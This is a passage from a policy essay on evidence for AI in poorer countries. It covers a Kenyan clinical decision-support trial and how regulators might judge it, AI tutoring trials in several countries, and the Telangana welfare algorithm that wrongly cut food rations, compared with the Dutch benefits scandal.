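The tool sometimes gave bad advice. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. If about a third of visits triggered a red alert, as in the earlier study, a million visits would produce about 14,000 unsafe or inappropriate alerts. Harm would depend on how often officers noticed the bad advice. They followed the advice fully in 20% of the reviewed cases and partly in 57%, and the doctors thought their response was unjustified in 72%.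 Officers seem to have ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

### Whether a regulator should require significance

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. For the Kenyan trial, the figure was 13%. A regulator that required statistical significance would reject AI Consult, even though the best estimate is that it prevents thousands of failures at very little cost.

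A regulator would be mistaken to read the result as showing no benefit. The researchers had planned for a much larger effect than they found, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so they had too few patients to detect a smaller one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes the same point about an American trial, whose result excluded a large benefit but not a modest one. For someone with no prior opinion about the tool, the Kenyan trial implies a roughly 90% chance that the tool reduces failures.

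A sceptic would be less impressed, because many promising tools do very little. Suppose that before the trial she thought the tool was unlikely to change the odds of failure by more than about 20% in either direction. Combining that view with the trial's results gives an estimate of about 1,300 fewer failures per million visits, or about $30 in fees for each one avoided, which is still cheap. But someone who distrusted the adjustment altogether would use the raw rates, which imply about 1,500 more failures per million visits.

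Regulators still have good reasons to require significance. If companies submitted 100 useless tools, a regulator that approved every tool with a favourable trial result would approve about 50, while one that required significance would approve two or three. Useless tools take up money and attention that clinics could spend on something that works. A low standard would also give companies little reason to pay for large trials, since a small one would be enough. And once every clinic uses a tool, researchers can no longer compare it with ordinary care.

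Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial who leads AI work at its sponsor, the health charity PATH, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The 2025 study gathered about 40,000 visits in 11 weeks, so at that pace the larger trial would take about nine months. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If none of its officers had the tool during those nine months, the best estimate implies about 1,500 failures that the tool would have prevented. With a trial that gave the tool to half of them, the figure would be about 750, and Penda would learn much more about whether the tool works.

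A regulator can therefore ask for better evidence without banning AI Consult in the meantime. It could allow the tool on condition that clinics introduce it in random order and record what happens to patients. This is reasonable because the tool costs 4 cents a visit, leaves the decision to a trained officer and can be switched off the same day. For an expensive product, or one that treats patients without supervision, the regulator should insist on convincing evidence before allowing it.

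For a cheap tool, I would worry less about proof of benefit than about the possible rise in admissions and deaths.

A regulator could set in advance the largest rise it would tolerate, and require the clinics to keep collecting data until they could rule out a larger one. That would also take a very large number of patients, but those patients would get the tool's probable benefits in the meantime.

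No regulator in Kenya made this decision. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which oversees medical devices, concluded that AI Consult fell outside its remit. In January 2026, five months before the trial's results were published, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, according to The Borgen Project, an American anti-poverty group. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, compared the two Penda studies in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026). He thinks AI could help close the gaps in African primary care, but warns against celebrating too early.

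### Evidence from other countries

Trials with written cases tend to show much larger benefits. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 58 doctors up to six cases each. Those who could consult GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. All the doctors had first taken a 20-hour course on using AI, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial.

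In a similar American trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a much smaller gain. This fits the claim that AI helps most where care is weakest, since the Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve. But the trials used different models, and the Pakistani doctors' training may explain part of the difference in results.

Training did not protect doctors from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 Pakistani doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. A tool that is usually right can therefore still do harm, because its users stop checking its advice.

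*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Rwanda that collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers, who have only brief medical training. Expert reviewers compared five AI models' answers to about 500 of the questions with those of local doctors and nurses. All five models outscored the clinicians in English. The four that could give usable answers in Kinyarwanda scored only slightly lower in that language and still outscored the clinicians. An AI answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's.

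The reviewers seem to have preferred the models' long, well-organized answers to the clinicians' short ones, and nobody acted on any of the advice. Having experts check the answers could also cost far more than producing them. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that checking would cost over $13 million a year if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, even at a tenth of what the study paid its reviewers.

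Where the internet is unreliable, a tool may have to run on the phone itself, which limits the size of the model. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline assistant that Ren built for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Of two models small enough for the phone, the more helpful one gave some dangerous answers, so Ren chose the safer one and rewrote its instructions to make it more useful. He withdrew a version that also worked in Swahili because nobody had tested its safety in that language. The assistant is still a prototype, and there is no evidence yet of how it performs with patients.

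Results also depend on what the AI replaces or is added to. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis did well in India, where it took over work from radiologists, and poorly in the Nigerian camps, where it was added to a symptom check. A ministry could not have predicted both results from the software's accuracy alone.

In the World Bank team's review, only 17 of nearly 10,000 health care articles, or 0.2 percent, were causal studies that measured such effects. That is too few to say which kinds of tool generally work in poorer countries.

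### Stronger models since the trials

The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

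These results are a good reason to expect better advice from a new version of AI Consult, but not necessarily much better health for patients. Most of the old model's red alerts were sound, and officers often failed to act on them. A stronger model will not change how officers respond unless they trust it more, and if they trust it too much, they may miss its remaining errors. A regulator that waited for a trial of the newest model would never approve anything, because a newer one would exist by the time the results came out. It would do better to approve the tool and require that each new model be tested on a standard set of local cases and that patients continue to be monitored.

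### Helping a clinician or replacing one

The case against waiting is strongest for people who have no clinician, and none of these trials tested AI as a substitute for one. Every patient in the Kenyan trial saw a clinical officer at Penda, which already audited its care. An earlier computer system and other quality programmes had raised Penda's compliance with treatment guidelines from 40%, the national level, to over 90%. The tool might achieve more in a weaker clinic, but such a clinic would be less able to install it and coach its staff.

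Helping existing clinicians could still matter a great deal. J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports that more than eight million people in poorer countries die each year from treatable conditions, and attributes 60% of those deaths to poor care. That is nearly five million deaths among people who did reach a clinic or hospital. AI could prevent only some of these deaths, but they show that a shortage of clinicians is not the only problem.

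Some evidence suggests that AI could do more by itself. In the first Pakistani trial, GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But the doctors did better in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs or contextual details that the model seems to have missed. Written cases also leave out much of a clinician's work, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded the findings. AI Consult could prompt Njeri to check the baby's heart, but she had to listen with a stethoscope and recognize the sound.

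A patient alone with a chatbot would also have no clinician to reject its bad advice. But if she would otherwise have gone to a drug shop or stayed at home, even a tool that makes more mistakes than a clinical officer could leave her better off. To find out, researchers would have to give the tool to some communities that have no clinician and compare their health with that of similar communities without the tool. The Kenyan results cannot answer this question because they measure only what AI adds to a clinical officer's care.

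## AI tutors where teachers are few

Every patient in the Kenyan trials saw a trained clinician. With an AI tutor, the pupil usually works directly with the software, and a teacher may do little more than keep order. Trials in schools therefore come closer to testing what AI can do where skilled people are missing.

### An after-school programme in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an after-school English programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. About half of the eligible pupils, typically aged 15, asked to join, and the researchers chose among them by lottery. Those chosen could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers with three days' training supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot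 to act as a tutor instead of giving answers, then walked around the room keeping pupils on task, but did not give lessons themselves.

On a paper test at the end of the programme, the lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the losers, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. The test covered computers and AI as well as English, and the gain in English alone was 0.24. Winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam. This result is more persuasive because the exam covered the whole year's work and wasn't written to fit the programme.

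The losers got nothing in place of the sessions, so these figures combine the effect of the chatbot with that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains much, because human tutoring achieves little in large groups. They could not check this, since no group had the sessions with teachers but without the chatbot. In addition, 36% of the winners and 50% of the losers missed the final test, though the gain remained after a conservative correction for these absences.

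The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and the researchers estimate that a full year would cost $124, nearly a quarter of the average annual income in a country as poor as Sierra Leone.

### What half a year of schooling means

Most AI tutoring has achieved less. The World Bank's economists report an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions, based on 17 estimates from six studies. Ten are American, and six of those come from a programme that alternated human tutoring with computer exercises before ChatGPT existed. The three African estimates average 0.29, compared with 0.10 for the other 14. That fits the claim that AI helps most where schools are weakest, but the African figures come from only two trials, and the Bank warns that small pilots may overstate the benefits. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports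 a higher average of 0.19 from 14 studies.

The Bank converts its gain of 0.12 standard deviations into 0.56 years of schooling, assuming that one standard deviation equals at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in poorer countries. The multiplier is large because pupils in these countries learn little in a year. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a year of school there raises scores by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The Bank used 0.21, the cautious end of that range. At 0.15, the gain would be worth 0.8 years.

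The conversion is generous in other ways. It uses the pace of learning in poorer countries to convert gains that pupils made mostly in the United States. It also covers only the subjects tested, whereas pupils study several in half a year of school. Gains measured just after a programme may also fade.

Converting test gains into years of schooling gives implausible results when the gains are large. De Simone and colleagues equate their gain of 0.24 standard deviations in English with 1.5 years of Nigerian schooling, and predict a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions. At the same rate, one year of after-school English would be worth roughly 8 to 14 years of school.

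### Better practice and worse exams in Türkiye

An AI tutor can also reduce learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Türkiye. During four maths sessions, some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI.

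Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The safeguards largely prevented the harm but didn't measurably improve learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

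In the World Bank's comparison, the 17% loss comes to only 0.09 standard deviations, less than a third of the Nigerian gain.

Unrestricted chatbots don't always harm learning, either. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use any AI tool scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later result could more easily be due to chance. Most who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it write for them submitted much better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Undergraduates at a selective college may be less likely than most 15-year-olds to have AI do their work for them.

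### Trials published in 2026

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers of randomly chosen classes used Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes kept their usual lessons. The chatbot replaced teaching time instead of adding to it, so the trial avoided the main weakness of the Nigerian one. Gemini ran in a mode that mostly responds with guiding questions, and an outside company set the tests.

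Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, though the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Dropping out was unrelated to whether a class had the chatbot, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments.

Pupils' gains varied widely around the average. On Google's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. In Nigeria, too, stronger pupils and those from better-off homes gained more. This is a serious problem for the argument from scarcity, because the children whom weak schools have failed most gained the least.

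Results from American schools are more modest. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches instead of giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as pupils gain from the same maths exercises without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI tutor can improve on ordinary practice software, but that this depends on making pupils work through their mistakes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI tools instructors had designed for their own courses raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations.

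### A chatbot for the teachers

AI can also help the teachers a country already has. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. Most were requests for facts or explanations, which a teacher with a good internet connection might have looked up online.

In Sierra Leone, loading an average web page from the search results used about 3,100 times as much data as receiving an answer from the chatbot. A thousand pages cost $2.41 in mobile data, while a thousand answers cost $0.30 in 2024 for data and computing. Those answers would have cost $30.70 in early 2022, so a government that waited two years would have paid about 1% as much.

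The researchers also asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate the chatbot's answers and web pages without knowing which was which. The teachers thought 10% of the answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the web pages. The chatbot worked only in English. That suited the teachers surveyed, 95% of whom spoke English at home, but the study contains no evidence on how well it would serve teachers who work in another language.

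Teachers' interest in the chatbot faded, with about 70% using it in their first month and roughly 25% in their seventeenth. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more. Brazil offers some evidence of learning gains. According to the World Bank, software that marked essays there gave teachers more time to discuss writing, and pupils did better in a college entrance exam.

### Whether the tutor needs a teacher

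The World Bank's economists conclude that AI tutoring works best alongside teachers, and Google calls the contribution of teachers in its trial essential. If they are right, the schools that most need AI tutoring have the fewest teachers to make it work. The Nigerian programme could run only in schools with computer labs, and every school in Google's trial had a monitor who charged the tablets and dealt with faults. In 2020, only 34% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access. For primary schools, the figures were 6% and 1%.

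The evidence that a teacher is necessary is weaker than those conclusions suggest, as the table shows.

| Trial | How pupils used the AI | Effect on later scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Studying maths alone on a phone during study hall | +0.36 |
| Nigeria | After school, with teachers supervising | +0.31 |
| Sierra Leone | In maths lessons that teachers planned and led | +0.26 |
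| Tennessee | In daily remedial maths sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Türkiye, with safeguards | In maths classes | −0.05 |
| Türkiye, unrestricted | In maths classes | −0.09 |

The highest figure comes from Ghana, where pupils studied by themselves for an hour a week, and the lowest from ordinary school classes. The trials differ in too many ways for this ranking to prove much. None of them tested the same tutor with and without a teacher, and a quarter of the 637 Ghanaian pupils dropped out. The Turkish results suggest that the tutor's design matters too, and a few good teachers can write hints for thousands of schools that lack such teachers.

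A supervisor doesn't need to be an expert. The Nigerian teachers mainly kept pupils working, which a less qualified adult could perhaps do. AI tutoring may therefore work better in schools where the maths teacher is weak at maths than in schools where the teacher seldom turns up.

A supervising adult may matter most for getting children to use the tool. In Google's trial, 69% of pupils completed at least 12 hours, whereas Google says voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%. Google estimates that 12 hours of use raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations. If only 5% of children did that much without supervision, the average gain across all children would be about 0.02 standard deviations.

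Many younger children cannot read well enough to use a text-based tutor. About 70% of ten-year-olds in poorer countries cannot read and understand a simple text. The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone enrolled only secondary pupils, so they are weak evidence about these children. A tutor that speaks and listens might reach them, but it would need to understand children's speech in their own language.

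### A low bar, and how to test it

Supporters of AI tutoring can reply that even a weak tutor may improve on the schooling these children now get. A gain as small as Tennessee's 0.06 would equal roughly a third of a year's progress in a typical poorer country's school. The Turkish pupils were harmed because a chatbot replaced practice that had been teaching them something, and a child with no teacher has less of that to lose. This reply shows that a mediocre tutor could be worth having, but not that children would use it without an adult or learn from it if they did.

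No existing trial can show whether children using an AI tutor also need an adult to supervise them. To find out, researchers could randomly divide villages with few or no teachers into three groups. Children in the first group would get the tutor alone, those in the second would also have a local adult to supervise, and those in the third would carry on as before. Researchers would then compare the first two groups to see whether the adult is necessary.

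Such a trial would have to count every child offered the tutor, including those who never opened it. It would need to test them on paper, without AI, some months after the sessions ended, and report separately on those who started furthest behind. It should compare the tutor with a cheaper alternative that a ministry could buy instead, such as workbooks. Researchers comparing two groups would need about 3,100 children in total for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, and considerably more if they assigned whole villages to each group.

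### Harm that looks like progress

A failed experiment is usually easier to undo in a school than in a clinic, because a teacher can take the chatbot away and teach the topic again, but nobody can reverse a death from a missed diagnosis. The World Bank describes a study of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 whose monthly exam marks fell by 20% in the six months after they started using AI. The earliest users' marks later partly recovered, perhaps because pupils, parents or teachers learned to manage the tool better. Pupils chose when to start, so AI may not have caused the whole fall.

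The same pupils' homework marks rose by 18% over those six months, which is why this kind of harm is hard to notice. A pupil whose homework has improved has no reason to complain, unlike a patient whose health gets worse. The Turkish pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Teachers could easily have missed the harm too, because a loss of 0.09 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile, a change too small to spot in a class of 40.

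If nobody notices the harm for years, it may become permanent. The Chinese pupils who had used AI scored 5 to 7% lower in the exams for senior high school and college, and a teenager who fails such an exam may never return to school. In Sierra Leone, fewer than two-thirds of children finish junior secondary school, so many would leave before anyone could repair the damage.

A ministry can reduce this danger without waiting years for a perfect trial. It could allow tutors that give hints instead of answers, introduce them in randomly chosen schools, and set a short paper test each term both there and in schools that don't have the tutors yet. With a few thousand pupils in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a learning loss that no single teacher could see, and it could withdraw the tutor before the next term. Banning AI tutors from schools would protect pupils less than it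 seems to, because many would keep using unrestricted chatbots for their homework.

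## A welfare algorithm in Telangana and the means of redress

A family cannot opt out of an algorithm that decides whether it gets food, whereas a pupil can close an AI tutor and a clinical officer can ignore an alert. The World Bank begins its chapter on regulation with a case in which a government's AI system denied subsidized grain to a 67-year-old widow because it mistook her late husband, a street vendor, for a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. The Bank does not name the woman or the government.

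She is almost certainly Bismillah Bee, who lives in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana. Al Jazeera's investigation, also published by the Pulitzer Center as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), describes a widow of the same age. In that account, her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, and the system matched him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The reporters visited Bee, so their details are more reliable than the Bank's.

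### How the system matched records

India promises cheap grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people. In Telangana, a city family qualifies if it earns less than 200,000 rupees (about $2,400) a year, has no four-wheeled vehicle or business, and has nobody in a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility through home visits and documents. In 2016 the state introduced Samagra Vedika, a system that combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The Hyderabad police had used it first, to profile people of interest.

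Clerks spell the same name in different ways, so the system cannot simply look for identical entries. It uses entity resolution, a technique for estimating whether two records refer to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps:

1. The software cleans the records and sorts them into groups that could plausibly match. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which would make about 72 quadrillion pairs if the software compared each one with every other.
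2. It scores how similar the records in each group are. Telangana's version appears to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name.
3. It treats a pair as a match if the score passes a threshold, then joins all the records that seem to belong to one person.

The system then applies the eligibility rules to the combined profile. If the profile includes a car, it tags the family as ineligible.

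A low matching threshold joins the records of strangers, while a high one misses people who do own a car. Syed and Ali are common names among Hyderabad's Muslims, so two unrelated men can easily share them. Good matching software gives less weight to a common name than to a rare one, but nobody outside the project knows whether Samagra Vedika does. The state also had a financial reason to prefer a low threshold. In its presentation on the system to the World Bank, it put savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later.

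Neither the state nor the vendor, the Indian company Posidex Technologies, has published the code. When the reporters requested it under India's right to information law, the state's IT department replied that the company had rights over it. The law lets officials release trade secrets if the public interest is large enough, but Amnesty International found no sign that they had considered this. Amnesty's researchers then tried to test Posidex's general matching product with invented records, but gave up after a year because access cost too much.

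### Seven years without a ration

The state cancelled Bee's ration card in 2016. Officials left her application for a new one undecided for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because her family supposedly owned a car. Her husband was dying of cancer at the time. The false match explains the rejection, but it is less clear why she lost the first card.

Bee traced the car to its real owner with help from a local non-profit. Officials accepted that the system had made a mistake, then refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which the reporters say was untrue. She was still waiting in January 2024.

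Officials could formally overrule the system at any point, but they had to give reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with it. Under that rule, a busy or nervous official will usually agree. S.Q. Masood, the activist who took the cancellations to court, told the reporters that people used to get answers from local officials, who now "just don't know".

### How many families lost food wrongly

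Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The algorithm cannot have caused every cancellation, since some predate it, and many of the families were probably ineligible.

The best evidence on mistakes comes from a review that the Supreme Court later ordered. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 requests for review and dealt with 205,734, and it approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The table shows how much the estimate of wrongful exclusions depends on how many cases one applies that percentage to.

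| Basis of the estimate | Families wrongly excluded |
|---|---|
| Requests approved by July 2022 | 15,471 |
| 7.5% of all requests for review | 37,000 |
| 7.5% of all cancelled cards | 140,000 |

The last figure may be too high, because families who knew they were ineligible had little reason to ask for a review. But the 7.5% may be too low, because the reviewers were state officials. Officials had turned Bee down even after accepting that she had no car, so a refusal like hers would count as correct.

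The state had claimed that the system attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The review's 7.5% figure does not directly disprove this, because it is a share of the reviewed cancellations, while the state's figure is a share of all the system's matches.

### The route through the courts

Masood first petitioned the Telangana High Court, which dismissed the case in March 2021 because the government had lifted its pandemic lockdown. Two Supreme Court of India judges called that dismissal "cryptic" on 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022). They directed the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field and to consider cardholders' objections without undue delay. They also ordered the state's most senior civil servant to explain what checks preceded the cancellations. Deccan Herald reported that the state had used 17 criteria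 to choose which cards to cancel.

The judges showed the state's lawyers little sympathy at the hearing, telling them, "It is not a luxury litigation" (quoted in Chowdhury 2022, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*).

Winning in court did not necessarily bring food. Maher Bee, another Hyderabad woman, applied for a card in 2018, and the state refused her because of a car she did not own. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg, and he could not drive. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible, but she had to wait until the state next issued cards.

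Few families could have sued on their own. Telangana Civil Supplies Department (2026) gives the standard ration as 6 kg of rice per person per month. At the prices in the investigation, a couple denied this ration would lose about 470 rupees a month, or 39,000 rupees ($470) over seven years. That is a serious loss for a poor family, but a lawyer's fees could easily exceed it. A single petition on behalf of everyone made more sense, but it needed an activist willing to bring it.

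### The position in 2026

Telangana's new government, elected in late 2023, at first used the same technology to issue new cards, South First reported in January 2024. A year later, a minister said officials would identify recipients through field checks, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana government to issue new ration cards from January 26* (2025). The state drew up a list of 668,000 eligible families from a household survey and planned village and neighbourhood meetings to hear objections, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1*. The meetings would let people object before a decision was final, which they could not do in the earlier cancellations.

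The new government has since issued 1.5 million cards, according to Hyderabad Mail's *Hyderabad tops beneficiaries under Telangana food security scheme*. Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026) reports that in August 2026 it began giving 10.5 million families cards with QR codes. Some wrongly excluded families have probably regained their rations this way, but a new card does not compensate them for the years they went without. It is unclear whether the government still uses Samagra Vedika in this process. Amnesty International lists similar systems in Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir.

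### The same failure in the Netherlands

The Netherlands, a rich country, made much the same mistake. Between 2015 and 2019, according to the World Bank, an automated system at its tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, a disproportionate number of them from migrant backgrounds. They were parents who had claimed childcare benefits, and the tax administration often demanded back tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their jobs, went bankrupt or divorced.

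| | Telangana | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal help | Indian law entitles women to free legal aid, but Bee relied on a non-profit | Subsidized lawyers for people on low incomes, and later free ones for the affected parents |
| Press | A small investigative team with outside funding | A national newspaper and broadcaster that pursued the story from 2018 |
| Courts | High Court dismissed the case; Supreme Court ordered a review in 2022 | Courts largely sided with the tax administration until 2019 |
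| Politics | No comparable inquiry | Parliamentary inquiry in 2020; cabinet resigned in 2021 |
| Money | A restored ration at best | At least €30,000 for each affected parent |

Dutch wealth did not prevent the harm or end it quickly, and many parents waited years for their compensation. The Dutch courts were arguably worse than the Indian Supreme Court. The Netherlands did better once the facts were public, because parliament forced ministers to answer for the failure and the treasury could pay.

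Telangana could also have paid. Giving 39,000 rupees to each of the 15,471 families would have cost about 600 million rupees, or $7 million, and Posidex advertises that its system can save a state a few billion rupees a year. A shortage of money does not explain why the state failed to repay people it had wrongly deprived of food, though it may explain why a poor state has few inspectors.

### Regulators and suppliers abroad

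Money is a more serious obstacle for regulators. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate for work such as investigations and complaints, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Most agencies would like more money, so the gap is more informative than either figure. Few low-income countries have such an authority, so the 43% may come from only a handful of answers. India, a lower-middle-income country, had no data protection authority when Telangana cancelled Bee's card.

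Getting redress from a company abroad is harder still. Kenya managed to suspend Worldcoin in 2023 partly because the project had to bring its iris scanners to places like shopping centres, where officials could stop them. Suspending the project did not recover the scans it already held, and a Kenyan court did not order the project to delete them until 2025. A chatbot company may have no staff or equipment in the country for officials to stop.

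Kenyan courts have also let people sue Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Workers who had screened Facebook posts in Nairobi for a contractor sued over their conditions and dismissals. In a separate case, Ethiopians sued over posts that they say incited killings during the war in Tigray. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in the workers' case in 2024, and the High Court rejected it in the Ethiopians' case in 2025. The first suit was filed in 2022, but these rulings only allowed the cases to continue and awarded no compensation.

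In 2026 Kenyan activists brought a broader case, arguing that the rapid spread of AI without safeguards threatens constitutional rights such as privacy.

A company can also threaten to leave. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025 for breaking consumer and privacy laws, Meta said it might withdraw from the country. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so Meta would lose a large market by leaving. A smaller country has less bargaining power, and its citizens would lose the service if the company left.

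None of these cases would have helped Bee, because the software came from an Indian company and her own state had stopped her ration. A government that bought only domestic AI would still need to let people challenge its decisions.

### Why weak recourse calls for more caution

Recourse affects how sure a government should be before it acts on a match. Suppose that the software reports that a family owns a car, and let p be the chance that it is right. If it is right, stopping the ration saves U months of grain that the family would otherwise have gone on receiving. If it is wrong, an eligible family goes without for T months. Let w be how much more a month's ration matters to that family than to the treasury. Stopping the ration does more good than harm only if

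p > wT ÷ (wT + U)

The table is based on the assumptions that a ration is worth three times as much to the family as to the treasury, and that an ineligible family would otherwise have kept its ration for two years.

| Time before someone corrects a wrongful refusal | How sure the state should be before stopping a ration |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% |
| 3 months | 27% |
| 1 year | 60% |
| 7 years | 91% |

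A match strong enough to justify stopping a ration where appeals take a month is far too weak where they take seven years. This is the precise form of the critics' argument about recourse, that preventing harm matters more where nobody repairs it. Poverty also calls for a stronger match, because a family with no savings suffers more from a lost ration, which increases w.

The argument depends on how long it takes to correct a mistake, and a country's income is only a rough guide to that. Before 2019, a Dutch parent would have been near the bottom of the table despite living in a rich country. Still, the World Bank's economists expect that where institutions are weaker, mistakes will last longer and citizens will have fewer ways to contest them. They oppose strict precaution in general but call for "a precautionary approach" to widespread harms that are hard to remedy.

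Telangana could have been cautious without banning the software, by using it to choose which homes to visit and supplying grain until someone had visited. If 7.5% of cancellations would have been wrongful without a visit, and each of those would have lasted seven years, a visit costing an assumed 500 rupees would have prevented an average loss of nearly 3,000 rupees.

### Build recourse instead

Supporters of faster adoption can reply that a government that offers people poor means of redress should improve them rather than give up a useful tool. Much of what Bee needed would have cost the state little. It could have written to her before cancelling the card, told her which record it was relying on, and given a local official the power to correct that record and a deadline for doing so. None of this requires expertise in AI. Of the 121 economies in a World Bank database, 43 already require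 that people be told when they are subject to an automated decision.

Governments can also put such protections into their contracts. American guidance from 2025 requires federal agencies that buy high-impact AI to assess its effects continuously, keep it under human oversight and let people appeal. Telangana bought its system through an open tender, so it could have made independent testing a condition of the sale.

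I find this reply convincing about what a government should do, but it does not justify using the system before the government has done it. A notice takes days to send, while a working appeals office may take years to build. Until people can get mistakes corrected quickly, the higher standard of proof in the table still applies.

### Officials also make mistakes

The other reply is that the officials an algorithm replaces may be no better. Jayesh Ranjan, the civil servant in charge of Telangana's IT department, told the reporters that the earlier checks had been opaque and had led to corruption. A villager denied benefits for not paying a bribe had little hope of appealing either.

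There is some evidence that the state's other methods were unreliable. The state had chosen pension recipients mainly from a household survey. For CAG of India's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme ‘Aasara Pensions in Telangana’*, the national auditor surveyed 480 recipients, and 32 of them, or 7%, were ineligible by their own account. That figure covers only payments to ineligible people, but Bee was eligible and was refused, and there is no comparable figure for wrongful refusals under the old system.

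In a fair comparison, officials and the software would assess the same applicants, and independent investigators would then visit the homes of those whose two assessments differed. Ranjan said departments had checked samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but the state has not published data that would let anyone confirm this.

An algorithm has one advantage over a corrupt official in that its mistakes leave a record. Once someone had found that the system confused Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali, engineers could have searched for every other match that relied on two common names and had those homes visited. Telangana lost much of this advantage by keeping the system secret. Without outside scrutiny, a badly chosen threshold can also cause the same error across a state of more than 30 million people, while a dishonest official usually affects one district.

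### Optional tools and imposed decisions

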